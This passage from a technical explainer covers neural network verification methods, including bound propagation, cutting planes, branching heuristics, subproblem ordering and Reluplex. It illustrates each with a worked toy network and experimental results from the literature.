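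Xu and co-workers' verifier used CROWN without the split constraints and had to call a linear-programming solver to detect impossible combinations of ReLU states. On a test network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their verifier averaged 2,455 branches per query, while β-CROWN with a widely used branching rule averaged 205. One of the 100 queries timed out for Xu's verifier and may account for much of its average. The two programs also differ in how they optimise the intermediate bounds.

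### Giving up some of the tightening

The multipliers can also narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. With h₁ active, the pre-activation of h₂ is x + 0.5. Subtracting β′x with β′ = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.5, so h₂ is always active and the bound on y can rise to −0.5. (In Wang and colleagues' formula, a neuron's range uses only splits in earlier layers, so this example, with both ReLUs in one layer, would need a small extension.)

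If the verifier optimises these ranges together with the final bound, it can get a tighter final bound than a linear program whose intermediate bounds are fixed. But this takes many parameters, because each neuron's lower and upper bounds need their own slopes and multipliers. For L layers of d neurons, the number of parameters grows in proportion to L²d². Wang and colleagues reduce this to L²d by sharing parameters among the neurons of a layer.

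Even so, they found it too slow to repeat this optimisation in every subproblem. Their verifier computes all the intermediate bounds once, at the root, and afterwards updates only those of the ReLUs it splits. The final bound still uses every split constraint, but the other neurons' ranges no longer shrink as the search goes deeper. In the example, a verifier that worked this way would leave the bound at −0.75 for the child with h₁ active, and would have to split h₂ as well. Wang and colleagues report that the extra splits take less time than the recomputation would on most of their networks, and that De Palma and co-workers observed something similar.

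Good intermediate bounds at the root are still valuable. For some small fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues used 80% of the time budget to compute intermediate bounds with a mixed-integer solver before the search began. They found this helpful, but the solver is too slow for much larger networks.

### Lagrangian decomposition

De Palma and colleagues solve the same linear program with a different method, Lagrangian decomposition. They divide the program by layer and give neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share. Each layer's problem is then easy to solve separately, but the copies may differ. A multiplier penalises each difference, and the algorithm adjusts the multipliers to raise the bound. As with β, the bound is valid for every setting of the multipliers, and at convergence it equals the optimum of the linear program.

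An earlier dual method by Dvijotham and co-workers has the same optimum as the method of De Palma and colleagues, who prove that any bound the earlier method produces before reaching that optimum can be converted into one from their own method that is at least as tight. In their experiments, their method also produced tighter bounds in the same time. This advantage matters because a verifier usually stops well before convergence.

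Wang and colleagues say that decomposition converges slowly, typically needing hundreds of iterations to come close to the linear program's solution, and that it cannot easily optimise the intermediate bounds at the same time. Their measurements support the claim about speed. On the smallest of three CIFAR-10 networks, with the same branching rule, De Palma and colleagues' verifier took about 8 milliseconds per branch and β-CROWN took about 0.6, although the figures for De Palma and colleagues' verifier came from its own paper.

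### Bounding many subproblems at once

Backward propagation and Lagrangian decomposition both suit graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. A query's subproblems share the network's weights and differ only in which ReLU states are fixed, in the slopes and multipliers, and in some of the bounds. The verifier can therefore process them together, layer by layer, like a batch of images. For convolutional layers, it can use the same fast routines as ordinary neural network software, whereas a standard linear-programming solver often treats a convolution as a general linear operation.

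De Palma and colleagues solve several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU. Wang and colleagues' verifier takes a batch of open subproblems, splits each one and bounds all the children together. The batch size was 1,024 for the three CIFAR-10 networks and up to 4,096 for some others, but only 8 for a residual network, presumably because larger networks need more memory per subproblem. Large batches help only if the search has enough open subproblems to fill them. The search starts with one subproblem and can at most double the number at each level, so filling a batch of 1,024 takes at least ten levels.

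Wang and colleagues collected results for several verifiers on 100 queries for the smallest CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. The four verifiers in this table all use the same branching rule, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds. The time per branch is the mean time divided by the mean number of branches.

| Bounding method | Mean time per query | Mean branches per query | Time per branch | Timed out |
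|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 2,320 ms | 36% |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s | 195,480 | 4.1 ms | 20% |
| Tighter relaxation, solved on a GPU | 382 s | 12,005 | 32 ms | 7% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 0.44 ms | 6% |

β-CROWN processed each branch about 5,000 times faster than linear programming did. Much of this speedup comes from using a GPU instead of a CPU, and the results come from different papers and probably different machines. The branch counts also include searches that timed out, so a slow verifier can have a low count even if it needed many more splits to finish.

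The third row shows that bounds that are quicker to compute are not always better. De Palma and co-workers also built this verifier, which uses a relaxation tighter than the triangle. Each branch took nearly eight times as long as with decomposition, but the verifier explored far fewer branches, finished in half the time and timed out less often. β-CROWN was faster still, despite using the looser triangle relaxation, because it processed each branch about 70 times faster.

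### Relaxations that link several ReLUs

Even with the best α and β, a verifier's bound can be no tighter than relaxing each ReLU separately allows. In the example, the root's bound of −0.75 comes from the point x = 0, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.75, which the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce.

A constraint on both ReLUs can exclude this point. For every x, h₂ ≤ h₁ + 0.5, because h₁ + 0.5 is the larger of 0.5 and x + 0.5. The false point violates this constraint because h₂ is 0.75 there and h₁ + 0.5 is only 0.5. Substituting the constraint into y = 2h₁ − h₂ gives y ≥ h₁ − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the verifier proves the property at the root without splitting.

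This is called a multi-neuron constraint. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) adds such constraints to backward propagation. Its verifier, MN-BaB, gives each constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0, which works the same way as β. At each ReLU layer, MN-BaB adds the γ terms for the multi-neuron constraints, replaces the ReLUs with lines of slope α, and then adds the β terms for the splits. In the example, γ = 1 is enough to carry out the proof above.

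Whether the extra constraints justify their added computation depends on how much each split tightens the bounds without them. Ferrari and colleagues argue that fixing one ReLU changes little in larger networks, and in networks not trained to be easy to verify, because so many of their ReLUs are unstable. Tighter bounds then make many splits unnecessary, and the researchers report proving robustness on up to 28% more images than earlier verifiers on difficult networks.

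In other experiments, bounds that were faster to compute gave better results. PRIMA, a verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints without splitting, proved 59.8% of 1,000 images robust on a small convolutional digit classifier, in an average of 42 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues' verifier, which uses ordinary triangles and many splits, proved 72.7% in an average of 7 seconds. An attack had shown that no verifier could exceed 73.2%.

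That comparison is between constraints alone and splits alone. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested MN-BaB, which combines the two, on four CIFAR-10 networks. MN-BaB verified no more images than β-CROWN on any of them and took roughly three to twelve times as long. Several of these researchers had developed β-CROWN, and most of the networks had been trained against adversarial inputs. The result does not rule out a benefit on the harder networks that Ferrari and colleagues had in mind.

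A verifier can also compute joint constraints for only a few ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, from May 2026, picks them with rules that verifiers normally use to choose the next split. These rules are already designed to find ReLUs whose separate relaxations are loose. The method bounds every neuron in the usual way, then derives joint constraints for the chosen group and uses them to tighten the bounds. It can repeat this with other groups. In Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, the method solved 49% more queries than the standard version and reduced the running time by 17%. The tests covered fully connected digit classifiers, so they don't show how well it works on convolutional networks.

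### General cutting planes

A multi-neuron constraint is one kind of cutting plane, or cut. Cuts are extra linear constraints that remove false behaviours from a relaxation without removing any true ones. Mixed-integer solvers rely on them heavily. Zhang and colleagues found that such a solver, given good intermediate bounds, sometimes quickly proved queries on which specialised verifiers timed out. It explored far fewer branches because its cuts had tightened the relaxation before branching began.

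Their method, GCP-CROWN, allows any cut of the form

p·z + g·h + r·δ ≤ d

The vectors z and h contain the pre-activations and ReLU outputs of all the layers, δ contains the state variables from the mixed-integer encoding, and p, g, r and d are fixed numbers. A single cut can therefore relate ReLUs in distant layers, or relate ReLU states to each other. In the example, h₂ is active whenever h₁ is, so δ₁ ≤ δ₂ is a valid cut, although it leaves the root's bound at −0.75. Each cut has its own non-negative multiplier in the backward pass. β-CROWN is the special case in which the only added constraints are the splits.

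GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver with branching switched off. The solver runs on the computer's ordinary processor while the GPU carries out branch and bound, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. If none arrive, it continues as β-CROWN. All the cuts are valid for the original query and so for every subproblem. (A verifier can also learn cuts from branches that it has refuted.)

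On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN averaged 4.1 seconds and 2,581 branches per query, compared with 118 seconds and 208,018 branches for β-CROWN with the same branching rule. Each branch took nearly three times as long, but there were about 80 times fewer. On a wider network, GCP-CROWN averaged 3 seconds and 2,095 branches, compared with 78 seconds and 116,913 branches for β-CROWN. On a deeper network, GCP-CROWN used more branches than β-CROWN (111 compared with 41) but took less time (3.9 seconds compared with 5.7), so a smaller search cannot explain the time saved there. The β-CROWN figures are from 2021, and differences in software or hardware may also have contributed.

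A few hard queries account for most of the improvement in the averages. On the smallest network, β-CROWN timed out on 3 of the 100 queries. Each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, so the three account for 108 of the 118 seconds in its average. On the other 97 queries, it averaged about 10 seconds. GCP-CROWN solved all 100, so the cuts mattered most on the queries that splitting alone could not finish.

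The benefit was smaller on seven other networks, most of them trained against adversarial inputs. GCP-CROWN proved 1.5 to 6 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on all seven, but its average time per image was higher on five of them and about double on one of those five. The mixed-integer solver with good intermediate bounds, used alone, was slower than GCP-CROWN on all seven and never proved more images.

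## Which ReLU is split, and which subproblem comes next?

A verifier has to choose a ReLU at every split, however tight its bounds are. If fixing that ReLU barely raises the lower bound, both child subproblems are almost as hard as their parent, and the verifier has to do the rest of the proof twice. Ten such splits on every path make the tree about a thousand times larger.

Bunel and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing where to split by comparing two input-splitting methods that computed bounds in the same way. One always halved the longest input range, while the other estimated which split would raise the lower bound most. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, the second method produced about a tenth as many subproblems.

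### Trying every candidate

The most thorough rule is full strong branching, which comes from integer programming. For every unstable ReLU, the verifier computes bounds for both children, then keeps the split with the best result. A common criterion is the lower of the two children's bounds, because the child with the weaker bound will need more work.

In the one-input network, y = 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x + 0.5). Splitting h₁ without recomputing the ranges left both children at the root's bound of −0.75, while splitting h₂ proved the property without further splits. Strong branching therefore picks h₂.

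Strong branching is slow. Bunel and colleagues needed 0.17 seconds per linear program on a digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs. If all of them were unstable, strong branching would have to solve 2,452 linear programs to choose a single split, which would take about seven minutes. De Palma and colleagues call it impractical for neural networks, and the rules that verifiers use are mostly designed to approximate it with less computation.

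### The BaBSR score

BaBSR is the ReLU splitter that Bunel and colleagues designed for convolutional networks. It estimates the benefit of each split with a formula instead of bounding the children. The formula comes from a backward pass in which two parallel lines enclose each unstable ReLU. Both have slope t = u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, which is higher by −ul/(u − l). The score is

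| min(tνb, (t − 1)νb) − (ul/(u − l))·max(0, ν) |

Here b is the bias in the ReLU's pre-activation, and ν is minus the coefficient of the ReLU's output h in the backward expression for s. If ν is positive, s falls as h rises, so the backward pass uses the upper line.

The last term is the loss caused by the upper line. Because ul is negative, subtracting the term adds a positive amount, ν times the line's height above the origin. Fixing the ReLU's state removes this loss in both children. If ν is negative, the backward pass uses the lower line, which has no constant, so the term is zero.

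The minimum accounts for the bias, which contributes −tνb to the lower bound before the split. In the inactive child it contributes nothing, a change of tνb. In the active child it contributes −νb, a change of (t − 1)νb. The formula uses the less favourable change, so the score estimates how far the split would move the bound in the worse child. BaBSR splits the ReLU with the largest score.

| Quantity | h₁ | h₂ |
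|---|---|---|
| Bounds l and u | −1 and 1 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| Slope t | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bias b | 0 | 0.5 |
| ν | −2 | 1 |
| Change in bias term, inactive child | 0 | 0.375 |
| Change in bias term, active child | 0 | −0.125 |
| Relaxation loss removed | 0 | 0.375 |
| Score | 0 | 0.25 |

BaBSR picks h₂, the ReLU whose split finishes the proof. The estimates happen to be exact here. For h₂ they predict a rise of 0.75 in the inactive child and 0.25 in the active one, and the triangle bound rises from −0.75 to 0 in the inactive child and to −0.5 in the active one.

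A single backward pass gives ν for every ReLU, so scoring a thousand candidates takes little more computation than scoring one. But the formula treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it leaves out how the new slope affects earlier layers and how the new constraint affects other neurons' ranges. Bunel and colleagues observed that the terms it keeps generally dominate when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes.

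### Where the score fails

The omitted effects can matter a great deal when neurons are correlated, as in the example, where both pre-activations depend on x with the same weight. A verifier that recomputes the range of h₂ can also finish the proof by splitting h₁, even though the score for h₁ is zero.

Bunel and colleagues saw the same weakness on their 81 artificial networks with highly correlated layers, where BaBSR was one of the two worst ReLU splitters. The other recomputed every range with linear programs, which took too long. A compromise that kept the BaBSR score but used linear programs for only one layer's ranges did better than both.

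The score is also unreliable when all its values are close to zero. Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest convolutional layer often did little to improve the overall bound. BaBSR therefore ignores that layer until the scores in the other layers become small, and then chooses at random, favoring the less sparse layers.

Bunel and colleagues suggest that BaBSR's estimates may also become unreliable after many splits. On the classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR beat a mixed-integer solver on easy queries but fell slightly behind on the hardest. On a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, it won at every level of difficulty. The problem would be less visible on this larger network because its linear programs were so slow that the search explored at least ten times fewer branches. This remains a conjecture, since they did not measure how accurate the estimates were at different depths.

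### Filtered smart branching

De Palma and colleagues use cheap scores to draw up a shortlist and then apply strong branching to the shortlist alone. Their rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), works as follows:

1. In each layer, pick the ReLU with the highest value of a modified BaBSR score and the ReLU with the largest relaxation loss.
2. Bound both children of every ReLU on this shortlist, using fast backward propagation.
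3. Split the ReLU whose worse child has the highest lower bound.

One of the test networks has 6,756 ReLUs in five hidden layers. On this network, FSB considers at most ten candidates and computes at most 20 bounds, while full strong branching could need 13,512.

The modified score replaces the less favourable child's estimate with the more favourable one, which raises the score of h₂ from 0.25 to 0.75. De Palma and colleagues describe this as a way to favour splits that help both children. Step 3 does favour such splits, because it evaluates each candidate by its worse child, although the formula itself seems to do the opposite.

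They compared four rules on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit. All four used the same bounding method, based on Lagrangian decomposition. One rule was a graph neural network that Jingyue Lu and Pawan Kumar had trained to imitate strong branching. Each cell gives the mean time and number of subproblems.

| Rule | 3,172 ReLUs | 6,244 ReLUs | 6,756 ReLUs, more layers |
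|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR score | 823 s; 146,700 | 524 s; 67,496 | 234 s; 15,443 |
| Modified score alone | 704 s; 125,989 | 300 s; 38,477 | 256 s; 13,573 |
| Graph network | 634 s; 92,904 | 275 s; 25,337 | 88 s; 3,959 |
| FSB | 546 s; 85,434 | 247 s; 20,324 | 32 s; 1,702 |

FSB performed best on all three networks, with 12, 6 and 0 timeouts compared with 20, 11 and 4 for BaBSR. The shortlist helped most on the deepest network, where adding it to the modified score reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of eight. The modified score alone was slower than BaBSR there, despite a smaller tree, because it tended to rank ReLUs in earlier layers highest, and the verifier then had to recompute more ranges.

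Lu and Kumar chose each query's radius so that the query would have a set level of difficulty for BaBSR. The benchmark therefore contains no queries that every verifier can solve easily, and the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary mix of queries.

### Effects on later layers

The BaBSR score treats the triangles in later layers as fixed, but splitting one ReLU can shrink them. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) adds an estimate of this indirect effect. Its verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with a line and an error term, and tracks how much each error widens the ranges of later neurons and of the output.

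The direct effect of a split is the amount of error that it removes from the relevant output bound. In the example this is 0 for h₁ and 0.375 for h₂. The full score also includes the ReLUs in later hidden layers:

score(h) = direct(h) + Σ α(h, h′)·score(h′)

The sum runs over every later ReLU h′, and α(h, h′) estimates the fraction of the error at h′ that splitting h would remove. Suppose h′ has a score of 2 and a pre-activation range of [−1, 4], and the error from h reduces the lower bound by 0.5. Splitting h would raise the lower bound from −1 to −0.5, halfway to the point where h′ becomes stable. So α is 0.5, and h′ adds 1 to the score of h. The verifier computes scores backwards from the last hidden layer, where there are no indirect effects. A similar formula scores the inputs, so the verifier can also halve an input range near the top of the tree.

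Henriksen and Lomuscio tested DeepSplit on seven networks from the 2020 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. They report speedups of 90 and 157 times over the two strongest competing verifiers on fully connected digit classifiers, and of 7 and 12 times on convolutional networks. These figures compare whole verifiers, none of which used a GPU. They are based on the total time each tool took on its own fastest queries, which may differ between tools.

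A separate test compared DeepSplit with and without the indirect effect on a digit classifier with two hidden layers. Both versions solved 75 queries, but including the indirect effect reduced the time from 430 to 32 seconds and the average number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643. This is strong evidence that effects on later layers matter, although it comes from a single small network.

### Rules that learn from experience

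The rules so far choose a ReLU using only the current subproblem. Marabou's pseudo-impact branching also uses the history of the search. It keeps a running estimate of each ReLU's effect on the sum of infeasibilities, which is the total amount by which a candidate assignment violates the ReLU equations. It then splits the ReLU with the largest estimate.

Lu and Kumar's graph network is trained before the search begins. It takes the structure of the network being verified as input and suggests which ReLU to split. If the suggested split turns out badly, the verifier falls back on the BaBSR score. In the table above, the graph network beat BaBSR on all three networks but did not beat FSB, which needs no training. De Palma and colleagues retrained it for their own bounding method but left out a step that adjusts it during the search, because that step had helped only modestly.

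*Learning to Split* (December 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error. At each node, the program receives the depth, the number of splits so far, and each candidate ReLU's bounds and scores under several existing rules, then chooses a ReLU and one of its two states. After the verifier finishes the resulting subtree, the program receives a penalty equal to the number of splits in the subtree divided by 2^k − 1, where k is the number of ReLUs that were still unfixed when it made the choice. The program first learns to imitate the existing rules, then experiments with its own choices.

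Imitation was essential, since training from scratch gave no overall gain. The form of the penalty may partly explain this. With 50 unfixed ReLUs, a subtree of a thousand splits and one of a million both receive a penalty below one billionth, so the program gets almost no signal that the smaller subtree is better.

The tests used Marabou on ACAS Xu networks, with a one-hour limit per query. Polarity, one of the rules compared, gives priority to ReLUs whose pre-activation range is balanced around zero.

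| Rule | Safety queries: mean time | Safety queries: timeouts (of 170) | Robustness queries: mean time | Robustness queries: timeouts (of 2,970) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 693 s | 23 | 328 s | 122 |
| Polarity | 771 s | 27 | 349 s | 144 |
| BaBSR score | 776 s | 25 | 377 s | 176 |
| Pseudo-impact | 1,347 s | 63 | 750 s | 563 |

The headline saving of up to 56% is relative to pseudo-impact, the weakest rule here. Compared with polarity, the learned rule saved 10% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries, and it needed slightly more iterations of Marabou's main loop. Training took about two hours for each set of queries. At these rates, the time saved makes up for the training time after roughly 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries, so the learned rule suits users who verify the same or similar networks many times.

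All four rules used pseudo-impact for the first three levels of the tree, so the experiment doesn't show how well the learned rule would choose the earliest splits, where a mistake does the most harm.

### Lookahead branching

Lookahead branching concentrates its effort on those early splits. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the verifier simulates two levels of splitting for each ReLU on a shortlist. It splits the candidate, updates the bounds, chooses one more ReLU in each child using a rule that needs less computation, and splits again. It then scores the four resulting subproblems, combines their scores and restores its original state before trying the next candidate. FSB is a one-level version of this, applied at every node.

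Marabou scores a split as pq/(p + q + 1), where p and q are the numbers of ReLUs it stabilises in each child. A split that stabilises 5 in each child scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises 9 and 1 scores about 0.8, so the formula favours balanced splits. The simulations can also produce bounds that hold for the whole subproblem, which Marabou keeps as lemmas. Marabou looks ahead from ten candidates at each node in the top five levels of the tree, then returns to the rule that needs less computation.

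Davis and colleagues tested lookahead on 2,355 queries with a limit of 30 minutes each. Across all benchmarks, it raised the number of solved queries from 1,192 to 1,228 with the BaBSR rule and from 1,174 to 1,201 with pseudo-impact, an increase of 2% to 3%. The largest gain, from 30 to 47 solved, came with BaBSR on a benchmark of 235 queries whose input regions are defined by patterns of neuron activity.

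Even the largest gain seems sensitive to the method's settings. With other settings, the method solved between 36 and 47 of the same 235 queries, and changing one parameter from 5 to either 4 or 6 reduced the total from 47 to 36. It still solved more queries with every setting than the 30 that BaBSR solved alone.

Neither of the two rules that need less computation is always better. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 ReLUs, pseudo-impact without lookahead solved 405 of 500 queries and BaBSR solved 370. On another digit classifier, with 20 layers of 20 ReLUs, pseudo-impact solved 130 and BaBSR solved 183.

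Davis and colleagues also added lookahead to α-β-CROWN, a GPU-based verifier that grew out of β-CROWN and normally uses FSB. They used lookahead for the first five rounds of branching on six image classifiers. Among the UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound, lookahead solved 413 and FSB solved 411, and lookahead's mean times were 8% to 22% shorter. The small gain is unsurprising, since FSB already looks one level ahead.

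The simulations save time on some queries and add time on others. In Marabou, one easy query took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it. A hard query took 538 seconds without lookahead and 66 seconds with it, including 7 seconds for the simulations.

### The order of subproblems

The choice of which ReLU to split determines the shape of the search tree for both SAT and UNSAT queries. The order in which the verifier visits open subproblems only determines how soon it reaches each part of the tree, and this affects the two kinds of query differently.

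On an UNSAT query, the verifier has to close every leaf, so changing the order of subproblems saves no work unless the verifier reuses information from one to speed up another. On a SAT query, it can stop at the first counterexample. Suppose one child of the root contains a counterexample that the verifier would find after 10 more splits, and the other contains none but takes 10,000 splits to rule out. A verifier that finishes one child before starting the other needs 10 further splits if it starts with the first child and 10,010 if it starts with the second.

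Bunel and colleagues split the subproblem with the lowest bound first. This is a natural choice for finding the exact minimum of s, because the overall lower bound is the lowest bound of any open subproblem and cannot rise until that subproblem is split. The argument is weaker for a yes-or-no verdict, because a low bound may mean that a counterexample is near, but it may also mean that the relaxation is loose.

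Depth-first search follows one path until it closes a leaf, then returns to the most recent unexplored sibling. It uses little memory, since at most one sibling per level is waiting, and it soon reaches subproblems with few relaxed ReLUs, where the bounds are more accurate. But a wrong choice near the root can commit it to a huge subtree that contains no counterexample, so the program in *Learning to Split* chooses a state as well as a ReLU.

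*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, which it estimates from the lower bound and the depth in the tree. Depth matters because a negative bound is better evidence of a counterexample when few ReLUs are still relaxed. A greedy version always takes the highest-ranked subproblem. Another version is modelled on simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some unpromising choices early on and fewer later, so that a misleading estimate near the root does not keep the search in the wrong part of the tree.

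The order of subproblems matters less when the verifier processes many in parallel. De Palma and colleagues take between 100 and 1,600 subproblems at a time, starting with those that have the lowest bounds. When all the open subproblems fit in one batch, the verifier processes them together, so their order makes no difference.

Order also matters less when few SAT queries reach the search. In the robustness tests in *Learning to Split*, verification with the learned rule produced 253 SAT verdicts and 2,595 UNSAT ones. Some verifiers also look for counterexamples before they branch. α-β-CROWN, for instance, starts with an adversarial attack, so the only SAT queries that reach its tree search are those on which the attack failed.

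## How do methods that split only on demand work?

When a subproblem is inconclusive, Reluplex first changes the candidate counterexample step by step to make it agree with the real network, instead of splitting the subproblem immediately as branch and bound would.

### A candidate with errors in it

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It keeps a value for every variable in the query, including the pre-activation z and the output h of each ReLU. These values always satisfy the linear equations that connect the layers, but a variable may lie outside its bounds, and h may differ from max(0, z).

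Simplex keeps the equations true by dividing the variables into basic and non-basic ones. Each basic variable has an equation that expresses it in terms of the non-basic ones. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it must first pivot, which means swapping that variable with a non-basic one and rewriting the equations.

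In the one-input network from the earlier sections, the equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = x + 0.5 and y = 2h₁ − h₂. Suppose the forbidden outputs are y ≤ −0.6, and that x, h₁ and h₂ all start at zero. Then y is also zero, which is too high for a counterexample. Lowering h₁ would lower y, but h₁ is already at its lower bound, so the only option is to raise h₂. The algorithm swaps y with h₂, which turns the third equation into h₂ = 2h₁ − y, and sets y to −0.6. This makes h₂ equal to 0.6. (Reluplex also gives every equation an auxiliary variable, which this example leaves out.)

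All the linear constraints now hold. If no variable could have moved within its bounds, the constraints would have been contradictory and the subproblem UNSAT. The candidate is still not a real counterexample, because the network computes h₂ = 0.5 at x = 0.

### Repairing one ReLU at a time

Reluplex has two ways to repair a ReLU whose equation fails. It can set h to max(0, z), or it can set z to h, provided that h is not negative. Either way, the variable that it changes must be non-basic, so a pivot may have to come first. The whole procedure is:

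1. If a variable is outside its bounds, correct it with simplex steps. If this is impossible, the subproblem is UNSAT.
2. If every variable is within its bounds and every ReLU equation holds, return SAT.
3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose equation fails and repair it, then go back to step 1.
4. If the count of repairs and repair pivots for one ReLU reaches a threshold, split that ReLU.

Katz and colleagues set the threshold at 5 because that worked well in their tests. In the example, both ways of repairing h₂ lead to trouble:

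| Step | x | h₁ | h₂ | y | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | h₂ should be 0.5 |
| Set h₂ to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | y is too high |
| Correct y by raising h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | h₂ should be 0.5 |
| Set z₂ to 0.6, which moves x | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | h₁ should be 0.1 |
| Set h₁ to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | y is too high |
| Correct y by raising h₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | h₂ should be 0.6 |

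The first repair leads back to the start, since raising h₂ is again the only way to lower y. The second repair breaks the equation for h₁, and repairing h₁ raises y. After the last correction, the error at h₂ is 0.2, twice its starting value, and another round like this would double it again. The query has no counterexample, so no sequence of repairs can succeed, but the repair rules alone cannot establish that.

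When the count for h₂ reaches 5, Reluplex splits h₂. In the inactive case, h₂ is zero and y = 2h₁, which cannot be negative, so simplex finds a contradiction immediately. The active case still allows x = 0.1, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.6, because the linear constraints don't connect h₁ to x. To refute this case, Reluplex must either split h₁ as well or tighten the bounds.

Repair works much better if the forbidden outputs are y ≤ −0.4. Simplex then starts with x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.4, but h₂ should again be 0.5. Setting it to 0.5 lowers y to −0.5, which is still forbidden, and every equation holds. Reluplex has therefore found a real counterexample, x = 0, with one repair and no split. The other repair, which moves x to −0.1, would also have worked, because the network's output there is exactly −0.4.

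The repair threshold and a standard rule for choosing pivots also guarantee that Reluplex terminates. Each run of simplex steps is finite, Reluplex repairs each ReLU at most a fixed number of times before splitting it, and no path in the search tree can split more ReLUs than the network has.

### Tightening bounds during the search

Reluplex also uses the simplex equations to tighten bounds. If a basic variable v equals Σ cⱼvⱼ, where the vⱼ are non-basic variables with bounds lⱼ and uⱼ, then

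v ≥ Σ(cⱼ > 0) cⱼlⱼ + Σ(cⱼ < 0) cⱼuⱼ

The upper bound has the same form with l and u exchanged. This is interval arithmetic, but it can also run backward through the network. Each pivot rewrites the equations, so a bound on the output can produce a bound on a hidden neuron or an input.

In the active case above, h₂ = x + 0.5, so x = 2h₁ − y − 0.5. Since h₁ ≥ 0 and y ≤ −0.6, x must be at least 0.1. The pre-activation of h₁ is then positive, which fixes h₁ as active without a split. The output becomes y = x − 0.5, which is at least −0.4. This contradicts y ≤ −0.6, so the case is UNSAT.

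The same rule can make even the split on h₂ unnecessary. The first pivot produced the equation h₂ = 2h₁ − y, which gives h₂ ≥ 0.6. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so the inactive case is impossible. Katz and colleagues' program tightens the bounds of the newly basic variable after every pivot, so it would find this bound right after the first one. The example shows why repair fails, but the full algorithm can prove the property without splitting.

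The program also tightens bounds from all the equations once every few thousand pivots. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current combination of splits is impossible and the program backtracks. Simplex solvers often tighten bounds sparingly because of the computation involved. Katz and colleagues found the extra computation worthwhile because the search no longer has to split the ReLUs that tightening fixes. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, they often found that all the rest had become fixed.

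The solver can also fix the phase of ReLUs that are only slightly unstable. For example, if a pre-activation's lower bound is −0.001, the solver can raise it to zero and treat the ReLU as active. Any counterexample it then finds is still real, but an UNSAT verdict would not prove the original property, because the raised bound excludes a few possible inputs.

### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

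The 45 ACAS Xu networks were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and together they need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and scores five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict".

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on one network and some on many, with 171 queries in total. Reluplex proved the property in 130 queries, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5. The table gives averages per network for six of the properties, leaving out timeouts and the one network for which Reluplex proved the second property.

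| Property | Networks and verdict | Time per network | Splits per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 UNSAT | 9,622 s | 37,131 |
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 35 SAT | 2,355 s | 8,129 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 670 s | 1,240 |
| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 297 s | 570 |
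| Intruder far enough away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 s | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 SAT | 40,102 s | 116,697 |

The 10% figure is the share of ReLUs that Reluplex had to split before the others became fixed, not the total number of splits. A search that never goes deeper than 50 levels can still contain hundreds of thousands of splits, as the proof that took 50 hours did.

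In the small example, repair led directly to a counterexample. On the ACAS Xu networks, it evidently did not lead Reluplex to one quickly for the second property, where the SAT queries needed more than 8,000 splits each on average. Katz and colleagues did not run Reluplex with repair switched off, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from repair and how much from tighter bounds. They did compare Reluplex with general-purpose solvers, which performed much worse.

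The counterexamples for the second property showed acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample for the last property in the table exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also found this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

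Katz and colleagues also studied global robustness, which requires that no two nearby inputs anywhere produce very different outputs. A query for this property needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. They could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Splitting on demand in satisfiability modulo theories

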